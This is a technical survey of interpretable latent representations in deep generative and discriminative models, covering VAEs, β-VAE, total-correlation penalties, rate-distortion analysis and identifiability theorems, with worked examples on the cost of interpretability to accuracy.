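# Interpretable latent representations in deep generative and discriminative models, and what they cost in accuracy

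## Latent representations, accuracy and interpretability

A deep neural network turns its input into layers of internal numbers before it produces an output. These numbers are called the network's latent representation of the input because they do not appear in the data. People usually cannot interpret them. For example, one number inside an image model may vary with colour, size and background all at once. Researchers have proposed many ways to train networks whose internal numbers have meanings that a person can state. Such networks may reconstruct, generate or predict less well than networks trained without this constraint. Whether they do, and by how much, depends heavily on what "interpretable" means and which kind of accuracy one measures.

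### Encoders, decoders and the code between them

The *3D Shapes Dataset* of Burgess and Kim (2018) contains computer-generated images, each showing a single solid object in a coloured room. The images vary in six properties, called factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. The three colours take 10 values each, scale takes 8, shape 4 and orientation 15. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 480,000 images. Each image has 64 by 64 colour pixels, or 12,288 numbers, all determined by the values of the six factors.

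An encoder is a network that maps an image x to a much shorter list of numbers z, and a decoder is a network that maps z back to an image. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, called z a latent representation or code. For each image, their encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), rather than a single code, and the decoder gives a distribution over images, p(x|z). *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists the layers of a typical encoder for 3D Shapes. The encoder passes the image through four convolutional layers (small filters that slide across the picture) and two ordinary layers, then outputs a mean and a spread for each latent variable. The decoder has roughly the same layers in reverse order.

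Ideally z would consist of the six factors, but nothing so far ensures this. A code can contain everything needed to reconstruct the image and still spread information about wall colour across all of its variables.

### Generative and discriminative models

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns a joint distribution over images and codes. The VAE produces a new image by drawing a code z from a simple fixed distribution, the prior p(z), and decoding it.

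Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) achieved the same goal with a different method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The two networks train against each other, and in the ideal limit the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere because generated and real images have the same distribution. The original design has no encoder, so finding the z that corresponds to an existing image requires another network. InfoGAN later added a term to the training objective that ties some of the noise variables to visible properties of the image.

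A discriminative model learns only to map inputs to labels. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (2022) turns 3D Shapes into a classification task by computing labels from the dataset's factors. One label is 1 when the object's scale index is at most 5 and its hue index is at least 3, both counted from zero, and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on this label has no decoder, but its last hidden layer serves as z, the code from which the final layer computes the answer.

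"Accuracy" therefore means different things for different models. For a classifier, it is the share of correct labels. For a VAE, it is reconstruction error or likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to real images. GANs have no explicit formula for that probability, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it by fitting a smoothed density to generated samples. They acknowledged that this method has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions. A claim that a GAN became interpretable "without loss" therefore relies on a less reliable measurement than the same claim about a classifier.

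A VAE's code has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, whereas the classifier's code can drop floor colour, wall colour, shape and orientation without causing any labelling errors. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, write that with plenty of data a purely discriminative model typically makes fewer errors on its one task, because a generative model makes stronger assumptions about the data and those assumptions are nearly always somewhat wrong. When labels are scarce, learning how the data are generated can help a classifier.

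### KL divergence, mutual information and the ELBO

Most of the training goals in this field use two quantities from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(z)\,\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over values drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each value's probability under q to its probability under p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping q and p generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

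Mutual information applies the same measure to a pair of variables. It compares their joint distribution with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(a;b)=D_{KL}\big(p(a,b)\,\|\,p(a)\,p(b)\big)$$

The mutual information between a and b is zero when they are independent, and it grows as knowing one variable removes uncertainty about the other. The factors in 3D Shapes vary independently, so a latent variable that records object colour exactly and nothing else shares log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, with object colour and zero bits with wall colour. A code that distinguishes all 480,000 images must carry about 18.9 bits, while the classifier's yes-or-no label needs at most one.

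A VAE should, in principle, make the real images as probable as possible. The obstacle is that p(x) is an integral over every possible code, and for a neural decoder nobody can compute it. Kingma and Welling get around this by bringing in the encoder. For any encoder q(z|x), the log-probability of an image splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]+D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

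The KL divergence on the right compares the encoder's distribution with the true distribution of codes given the image. One cannot compute that either, but it cannot be negative, so the remaining part can never exceed log p(x). This remaining part is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and since p(x,z) = p(x|z)p(z) it can take a more telling form:

$$\text{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

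The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can reconstruct an image from codes drawn for it. The KL term penalises differences between the distribution of codes for each image and the prior. Training maximises the whole expression, which pushes up the likelihood of the data and brings the encoder closer to the true distribution of codes.

For a single latent variable with a standard normal prior and an encoder output of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero and the variable carries no information about the image. If it outputs the more precise and distinctive code μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, the penalty is about 3.8 nats. A VAE therefore trades reconstruction accuracy against the KL penalty even when its variables don't need to be interpretable.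 Making a latent variable line up with a factor of variation takes something beyond the reconstruction and KL terms.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that many papers claim it without defining it. He distinguished several meanings of the term. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, which is possible with perhaps 20 parameters but not with a thousand. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. Post-hoc interpretation explains a model's outputs afterwards, in words, pictures or similar examples, and need not describe the mechanism that produced them.

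Work on latent representations mostly aims to make the variables in z explainable, which is one part of decomposability. It rarely offers simulatability. Even if all six variables of a 3D Shapes code were perfectly readable, nobody could follow by hand how the convolutional layers computed them. Within this narrower aim, researchers use "interpretable" in three senses.

In a disentangled representation, each latent variable responds to only one factor. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe the ideal case, in which changing the variable for an image's style alters the style but not the content. In the 3D Shapes dataset, changing the variable for wall color would change only the color of the wall.

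A latent representation can be interpretable because it has a simple relation to named attributes. A person chooses these attributes, or concepts, in advance, and the model must expose each in an easily read form, such as a single score for "the object is a cube". This usually requires attribute labels for at least part of the data. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) compares concept-based methods with disentanglement methods on datasets that include 3D Shapes.

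In a sparse representation, the model has many features but each input activates only a few, so a reader has a short list to inspect. Sparse autoencoders apply this idea by rewriting a trained network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set.

A representation can easily be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. A variable that follows only wall colour but runs through the ten hues in a scrambled order would pass as disentangled, yet it would have no simple relation to the named colour. A code with one on–off feature for every value of every factor has 57 features, exactly six of which are on for any image. It is sparse and its features are easy to name, but each factor occupies several variables. Sparsity alone guarantees very little. A code with 480,000 features, one per image, has only one active feature for any image and explains nothing.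 This is why Lipton asked that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. A loss of accuracy measured under one definition does not apply to the others.

### The joint objective and the Pareto frontier

The usual way to get readable variables is to add a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interpretability}}(\theta)$$

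Here θ is the network's weights, and λ, zero or greater, sets how much the interpretability term counts. For a VAE, the accuracy loss is the negative ELBO, and β-VAE gives extra weight to the KL term already in the ELBO. For a classifier, the accuracy loss penalises wrong labels, and the added term might penalise wrong concept scores. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, objected that joint training may reduce accuracy and cannot help with a model already trained.

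The added term is also only a proxy for the desired property. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, distinguishes the property itself, the surrogate loss meant to produce it, and the diagnostic that checks whether it is present. One common surrogate penalises statistical dependence among the latent variables. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which introduced a method of this kind called FactorVAE, points out that this dependence can fall to zero without making the code more disentangled, because it also disappears when all variables but one stop carrying information.

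Plotting each trained model with interpretability on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis shows the effect of λ. A model trained with λ at zero has low interpretability and probably high accuracy. Larger values of λ should increase interpretability and, at some point, reduce accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and strictly better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, along which higher interpretability always means lower accuracy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends comparing whole frontiers, because reporting a single point per method invites the suspicion that someone chose a favourable one.

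How accuracy falls as a model becomes more interpretable matters as much as whether it falls. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) studies a penalty that pushes a network towards a sum of functions of one input each. On a dataset of Californian house prices, every step towards that form reduced accuracy, but almost all of the drop came in the last stretch, where the penalty suppressed interactions that the network needed. Accuracy stayed nearly flat before that, so "interpretability reduces accuracy" is a poor summary of the result. On smaller datasets, the additive models outperformed the unrestricted network. The experiments used predictors on tabular data rather than latent codes, so they show only a possible shape for the trade-off in latent representations.

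Tracing the frontier with a weighted sum of two losses ordinarily takes a separate training run for each weight λ, and no λ can reach points where the frontier dents inward. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) offers a way to recover a whole frontier with about as much compute as one run, though someone must still choose which point to deploy. The points it finds are only "stationary", meaning that no small change to the model's parameters improves every goal at once, and a better model may exist further away.

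### What "there is a trade-off" can mean

People who say that interpretability costs accuracy may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does nothing for another.

**The best interpretable model may be less accurate than the best model overall**, whether or not training would find either. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction to a subset of the available models, so the best interpretable model can equal the best model overall but cannot beat it. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states that a trade-off arises only if none of the models whose loss is within some small margin of the best is interpretable. He thinks it a mistake to assume such a trade-off in advance. Reconstruction on 3D Shapes seems to involve no trade-off, since six readable values determine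 every image and a flexible enough decoder could redraw it from them. Nobody has a complete list of factors for ordinary photographs, so the same argument can't be made there.

**Training finds a worse model in practice.** A good readable model may exist, but training may miss it because the surrogate is crude, λ is badly set or the search is hard. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic in which finding a short formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, while finding a longer one is not. In a synthetic benchmark, Quellec found that trade-offs depended on the prediction target, the form of the surrogate, the parameterisation and the optimisation. The clearest case is FactorVAE, which achieved better disentanglement scores than β-VAE on 3D Shapes at the same reconstruction quality. At least part of β-VAE's loss in reconstruction quality was therefore due to its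 method, not to disentanglement as those scores measure it. Most experiments address this claim, though researchers sometimes write as if they had shown that no better readable model exists.

**The loss of accuracy is hidden because the model only looks interpretable.** Suppose a classifier must predict the scale-and-hue label from a single score named "object hue". A score that encoded only hue would not be enough, since the label also depends on scale. But the network could output 3.0 for a small object and 3.2 for a large one of the same hue. Accuracy would stay high and the score would still track hue closely, while the final layer used the decimals to distinguish small objects from large ones. Information in a concept score that helps the prediction but lies outside the concept's stated meaning is called leakage.

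Explanations added after training raise a related problem. As Fazelpour notes, many of them do not restrict the model and so do not reduce its accuracy, but their reliability remains in doubt. Lipton warned that a method tuned to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading explanations. Accuracy figures alone will not reveal these problems. For the hue score, one would have to round off the decimals and see whether accuracy falls.

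## The mathematics of an interpretability penalty

The interpretability penalty in β-VAE is extra weight on the ELBO's KL term. Because that term has an exact formula, one can calculate what the extra weight removes from the latent code and how much of that loss relates to interpretability.

### The β-VAE objective

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, started from a constrained problem: maximise the reconstruction term while keeping the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the prior below some limit ε. A code that stays close to their prior, a standard normal with independent components, can carry only limited information about the image, and its variables should also tend towards independence. The standard treatment of such a constraint attaches a multiplier β to it. The limit ε then contributes only a constant, which leaves

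$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Setting β to 1 gives the ELBO. Higgins and colleagues proposed values above 1 and warned that these may blur reconstructions, because a code with limited capacity loses fine detail. They also found that disentanglement improves as β rises, then deteriorates once the code has room for fewer variables than the data have factors, so that several factors end up in one variable.

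Experiments have used values of β from 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes to 250 for photographs of celebrities. A value of β therefore means little unless the dataset, network and decoder are also given.

### Three costs inside the KL term

The KL term applies to each image separately, whereas disentanglement is a property of the code across the whole dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, connected the two by averaging. Let q(z) be the mixture of the encoder's distributions over all N training images, and let q(z_j) be the distribution of the j-th variable within that mixture. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) and by the product of the q(z_j) changes nothing, but it splits the logarithm inside the KL term into three:

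$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\log\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)}$$

Now average over images and over the codes drawn for them. The prior is itself a product of one distribution per variable, so the last ratio breaks up into separate ratios, and the average KL term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

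The first term, I(x;z), is the mutual information between image and code. The middle term is the total correlation, which measures how far the latent variables are from being independent. If two variables in a 3D Shapes code both recorded only object colour, as one of ten values, they would be copies of each other, with a total correlation of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The final sum measures how far each variable's individual distribution is from its prior, for instance because its spread is too large.

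The last two terms are nonnegative, so the average KL term is an upper bound on the mutual information. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) also notes this bound, using a coarser decomposition.

Raising β multiplies all three terms. A code that tells all the 3D Shapes images apart needs 18.9 bits, or about 13.1 nats. Even if each factor had its own variable and the total correlation were zero, the penalty for this code at β = 4 would be at least 52 nats instead of 13. The only way to reduce the penalty is to make some images harder to tell apart, which makes their reconstructions worse.

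Chen and colleagues credited β-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation. If they are right, the additional penalty on mutual information discards information without improving disentanglement. Other researchers had argued that penalizing mutual information itself encourages compact, disentangled codes, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes the term's role as controversial.

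### Rate and distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, described the same conflict in the language of data compression. Their rate R is the average KL term. Their distortion D is the average of −log p(x|z), the reconstruction term with its sign reversed. If H is the entropy of the data, a fixed number that measures how varied the images are, then for any encoder, decoder and prior

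$$H-D\;\le\;I(x;z)\;\le\;R$$

The sum of distortion and rate, D + R, can never fall below H, so low distortion requires a high rate. The negative ELBO equals D + R, and β-VAE minimises D + βR. Each β selects the point on the curve of best achievable pairs where reducing the rate by one more nat would add β nats of distortion.

Alemi and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST handwritten digits at several values of β. Its decoder generates each pixel using the pixels already generated, so it can produce a plausible digit without a latent code.

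| β | Rate R (nats) | Distortion D (nats) | D + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 |

At β = 0.1 the reconstructions were nearly perfect, but new images drawn from the prior were very poor. At β = 1 the code kept the digit's class and stroke width, and the decoder filled in the rest. At β = 1.1 the code held no information about the input. The model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, but the new digits it generated looked good.

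Between the last two rows, the ELBO changes by only 0.3 nats while the information in the code disappears. Likelihood is therefore a poor guide to what a code contains, and it can stay almost constant while reconstruction accuracy collapses. Alemi and colleagues tested a toy problem whose true latent variable shared 0.5 nats of information with the data. A model trained with an ordinary ELBO fitted the data distribution perfectly, but its code carried only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats, it recovered the true variable almost exactly.

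### A linear Gaussian example

A case small enough to solve by hand shows which information the penalty removes first. Suppose the data have three independent, normally distributed components with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and each component has its own latent variable. The decoder is linear, and its noise variance is set to 0.1 for every reconstructed value.

Take a component with variance s. The encoder outputs a multiple of it plus noise of variance τ², scaled so that the latent variable has a total variance of 1, like the prior. (Any other scale would add to the divergence from the prior and improve nothing.) The best linear decoder then leaves an expected squared error of d = sτ², and the KL term averages −½ ln τ², which equals ½ ln(s/d). Apart from a constant, the component's share of D + βR is

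$$\frac{d}{2\times 0.1}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\ln\frac{s}{d}$$

The derivative with respect to d is zero at d = 0.1β. The error d never needs to exceed the component's variance s, because a decoder that always outputs the component's mean already achieves an error of s. So d is the smaller of 0.1β and s, and a component is encoded only if its variance exceeds β times the decoder noise.

At β = 1, every component is above the threshold of 0.1. The total squared error is 3 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the code carries ½(ln 40 + ln 10 + ln 2.5) = ½ ln 1000, or 3.45 nats. At β = 4, the threshold is 0.4 and the third component drops out. The error is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.05, and the code carries ½(ln 10 + ln 2.5) = ½ ln 25, or 1.61 nats.

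| β | Squared error by component | Total error | Code carries (nats) | Fall in ELBO from β = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.41 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.61 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 6.99 |

Each latent variable follows exactly one component in the first row, so the code is already as disentangled as it can be and its total correlation is zero. All 3.45 nats are mutual information. In the later rows, the β penalty only removes information about the data, without making the latent variables more independent. The component with the least variance is lost first, which matches a remark by Higgins and colleagues that β-VAE tends to lose factors that change only a few pixels.

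Multiplying the whole loss by the decoder's noise variance leaves β and the variance only as a product, so only that product affects the code. A β-VAE with β = 4 and noise variance 0.1 learns the same code as an ordinary VAE with noise variance 0.4. The same reported β can therefore be a mild or severe penalty, depending on a noise setting that many readers never check.

### Raising the capacity during training

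If a high β is useful mainly because it forces the network to deal with one factor at a time, the restriction need not last. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, replaced the fixed weight with a target C for the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\gamma\,\big|D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|$$

They set γ to 1000, large enough to hold the KL term close to C, and raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The absolute value penalises a code that carries too little information as well as one that carries too much. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this method AnnealedVAE.

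Burgess and colleagues tested how the network would use each extra nat by giving a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background. The model learned how precisely to encode each factor. Below 5 nats, it encoded only horizontal and vertical position. It began to encode scale at around 6 nats, and its reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. In the linear example, components also enter one after another as β decreases. The component with variance 4 enters once β falls below 40, the next below 10 and the last below 2.5.

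Burgess and colleagues concluded that the schedule removes the earlier trade-off with reconstruction. Good reconstruction is unsurprising, because dSprites has 737,280 images and telling them all apart takes only 13.5 nats. By the end of training, the target no longer forces the code to discard anything. Any lasting benefit to disentanglement must then come from the order in which the network learned the factors, and as evidence for that they offered pictures rather than scores. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that a hand-set schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on other datasets.

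### Penalising total correlation alone

The three-part split suggests a more selective penalty. Chen and colleagues gave each part its own weight and found that only the weight on total correlation made much difference. Their β-TCVAE leaves the other two weights at 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-I(x;z)-\beta\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)-\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

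FactorVAE has the same objective in another notation. It subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary ELBO, and *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out that the two objectives agree when γ = β − 1. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on q(z) and therefore on the whole training set. FactorVAE trains an extra discriminator network to estimate it. Chen and colleagues use a weighted formula on each small batch of images, which needs no second network but gives a biased estimate.

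When the factors are independent, this penalty need not worsen reconstruction. In the linear example the total correlation is zero, so β-TCVAE leaves the error at 0.30 and the code at 3.45 nats whether β is 4 or 400. The penalty also need not worsen reconstruction for an ideal code of 3D Shapes.

Suppose two factors, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8. If each factor has its own latent variable, the variables are also correlated, so the code is penalized even though it is the one a reader would want. Training can reduce the penalty by adding noise to both variables, which weakens their correlation but makes reconstruction less accurate. If the decoder noise is 0.1 and the decoder reconstructs each factor only from its own variable, a weight of β = 6 on total correlation raises the best squared error per factor from 0.10 to about 0.18.

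Alternatively, the network can encode the sum and the difference of the two factors, which are uncorrelated. The error stays at 0.10 and the total correlation falls to zero, but neither variable represents a single factor. Even an ordinary VAE's objective would favor this code, because it uses 1.79 nats, compared with 2.30 for the readable one.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, proved a general version of this for linear transformations of a code when the attributes are known. Requiring the latent variables to be uncorrelated can never strengthen their match with the attributes and usually weakens it. For the two factors above, their formulas give a correlation of 1 between each variable and its factor if the variables may be correlated with each other, and 0.89 if they must be uncorrelated. If each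 variable must also be uncorrelated with the other factor, the correlation drops to 0.6. Because the transformations are invertible, they lose no information, so these requirements make the variables less interpretable without worsening reconstruction.

The conflict does not always prevent disentanglement in practice. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE on synthetic faces with correlated pose angles and still obtained some disentangled codes, though less often than with independent angles.

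### The information bottleneck

For a discriminative model, the corresponding objective is older than the VAE. The information bottleneck asks for a code z that keeps information about a target y, such as a class label, and discards the rest of the input:

$$\max\;\; I(z;y)-\beta\,I(x;z)$$

Here compression can have little effect on accuracy. For the yes-or-no label on 3D Shapes, a classifier's code can drop more than 12 of the 13.1 nats that an autoencoder needs. Adel and colleagues build on a bottleneck objective to interpret models, and some concept classifiers also train with one.

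Burgess and colleagues describe β-VAE as closely related to this principle. If y is simply x, the objective becomes (1 − β)I(x;z), and for any β above 1 the best code is an empty one. β-VAE can avoid this because it uses bounds on the mutual information. It replaces I(y;z) with H − D and I(x;z) with R, which gives H − D − βR, the β-VAE objective plus a constant. The bounds allow a compromise between reconstruction and compression only when the decoder is imperfect. In the linear example, the decoder is imperfect because its noise is fixed at 0.1. If it could learn its own noise level for each component, H − D would equal R, and an empty code would again be best for any β above 1.

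The bottleneck also does not determine which latent variable encodes which factor. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of z, so a minimal code may be as hard to interpret as one that carries extra information.

### Why the variables line up with factors at all

Total correlation has a similar limitation. If q(z) matches the standard normal prior, rotating the whole code blends each variable with all the others but leaves them independent. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proved that such a rotation changes neither the exact likelihood nor the ELBO, as long as the decoder undoes it. In the paper's example, a code for faces has variables for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the code would reconstruct the face equally well, but its variables would mean nothing individually.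 Independence therefore cannot fully explain why β-VAE produces readable variables.

They traced the alignment to a simplification made for convenience in the standard implementation. The encoder outputs one mean and one spread per latent variable, so the noise it adds is independent across variables, and this restriction breaks the symmetry. Their analysis assumes that training has split the latent variables into active ones, which have little noise, and passive ones, which carry only noise and which the decoder ignores. They call this the polarised regime and report that VAEs enter it early in training.

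The mechanism is visible in a linear decoder, where the j-th column of the matrix is the change in the output when z_j increases by one unit. Noise of variance σ_j² in z_j adds σ_j² times the column's squared length to the reconstruction error. The KL term approximately fixes the product of the noise variances, so the error is smallest when the product of the column lengths is smallest. For a given stretching of space, that product is smallest when the columns are at right angles.

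Suppose two components have variances 4 and 1. If each has its own latent variable, the squared column lengths are 4 and 1, and their product is 4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both squared lengths 2.5, which raises the product to 6.25. With the same KL penalty, the rotated code has 25% more noise-induced error. Rolínek and colleagues extended this argument to nonlinear decoders, where it holds locally around each code. They also noted that the preferred directions are those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

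Burgess and colleagues had already hypothesized that β-VAE separates components that contribute unequally to reconstruction. The calculation supports this, but when two components have equal variances, the product is the same at every angle and the preference vanishes. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites contribute equally, yet Higgins and colleagues found that the position variables usually followed the horizontal and vertical axes, so the linear argument cannot fully explain the alignment.

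PCA directions also need not be factors. In the correlated example, they are the sum and the difference of the factors. Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, accept the polarised regime and mention later work that found "mixed" variables active for only part of the data, but still conclude that a standard VAE may learn entangled combinations. Their remedy uses information about experiments. If one measurement depends only on an object's mass and another only on its charge, a code that must predict each measurement from as few variables as possible has to separate mass from charge. If the second measurement depends on both mass and charge, a code containing mass and mass-plus-charge would do as well as one containing mass and charge.

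### Finite data, imperfect training and human meaning

All these derivations treat the training images as the whole data distribution. In the three-part split, I(x;z) is information about which of the N training images the encoder received, so a code that memorised each image's number would count as fully informative. Higgins and colleagues also saw signs that disentanglement improves when the training set samples each factor more densely, which the formulas don't account for.

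They also describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE many times from different random starting weights. The better half of the runs scored well, but the other half could still do badly on the same objective. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues estimated that a powerful enough model could keep D + R near 80 nats at any rate up to about 80, by moving information from the decoder to the code without raising the sum. Real models fell well short of this at high rates. The 128 nats at β = 0.15, and any trade-off measured there, therefore partly reflect the limits of current networks.

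The penalty depends on a component's variance, and nothing in the equations represents its meaning to people. Quellec treats meaningfulness as relative to an application, something a person has to specify before any objective can include it. In the linear example, the third component is lost once β reaches 2.5, even if it is the one a doctor or engineer cares about. If that component is recorded in units a quarter the size, its variance becomes 4 and it survives until β reaches 40, although neither the world nor anyone's interest in the component has changed.

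## Theorems on recovering factors and on the cost of restricting a model

Many different codes can fit the same images equally well, and a standard VAE tends to learn one of them partly because of how its encoder adds noise. A theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can identify the true factors from unlabelled data, however much data it has. Separate results from learning theory establish when restricting a model to interpretable forms must reduce accuracy and when it can improve accuracy.

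### Unlabelled data do not determine the factors

Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution, and a process g that turns them into an image. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$r_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables r₁ and r₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair (r₁, r₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second process could start from r₁ and r₂, rotate them back and apply g, and it would produce the same images with the same probabilities.

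Raising z₁ by one unit raises r₁ by 0.71 and lowers r₂ by 0.71. A code that separates z₁ from z₂ is therefore disentangled if the first process made the images and entangled if the second did. No one can tell from the images alone which process made them, however many images there are.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this happens with any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. For every such z there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

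$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

Every component of f(z) thus depends on every factor.

The proof reduces each case to the normal one. It replaces each factor by its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard normal values, rotates them and then reverses the conversions. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and take the values 0.9 and 0.5. Their normal equivalents are 1.28 and 0. The rotation above turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.18. The new variables are still independent and uniform, which they would not be if the rotation had been applied directly to the original factors.

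The problem had come up earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from their mixtures. If the mixture is linear and the signals are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee does not extend to general nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and say their main addition is to construct completely entangled alternatives explicitly.

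The theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises that even infinite data would not help in that setting, but that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. To recover those factors, a method needs both a preference for certain codes and data whose true factors match that preference. The VAE's preference for PCA directions meets only the first requirement.

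The theorem also does not establish a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The processes based on z and on r assign every image the same probability, so a generative model that uses the true factors fits the data as well as one that mixes them. Likelihood therefore cannot be used to choose between them, and any loss of accuracy comes from the method used to select the interpretable code, such as the extra KL penalty in β-VAE.

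### An auxiliary variable

In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) gave conditions under which a second observed variable u, such as a class label, a time index or an earlier observation, removes most of the ambiguity. Their model, iVAE, gives the latent variables a prior that depends on u and requires them to be independent for each value of u.

If u is a class label, it helps recover the factors only if it affects them in sufficiently different ways. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in class A, while in class B the variance of z₁ is 4 and that of z₂ is still 1. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ within class B is then ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so the rotated variables are not independent there, which the model does not allow. If class B instead only shifted the mean of z₁ from 0 to 3, or multiplied both variances by four, r₁ and r₂ would be independent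 in both classes and the labels would not rule out the rotation.

The general theorem assumes that each latent variable, given u, follows an exponential-family distribution, a class that includes the normal. The decoder must map different codes to different images before noise is added, and the noise must meet a mild condition. With n latent variables, each with a distribution described by k statistics, u must take at least nk + 1 values whose effects differ enough to make a certain matrix invertible. For example, if there are six normal latent variables whose means and variances both depend on u, then k = 2 and u must take at least 13 such values.

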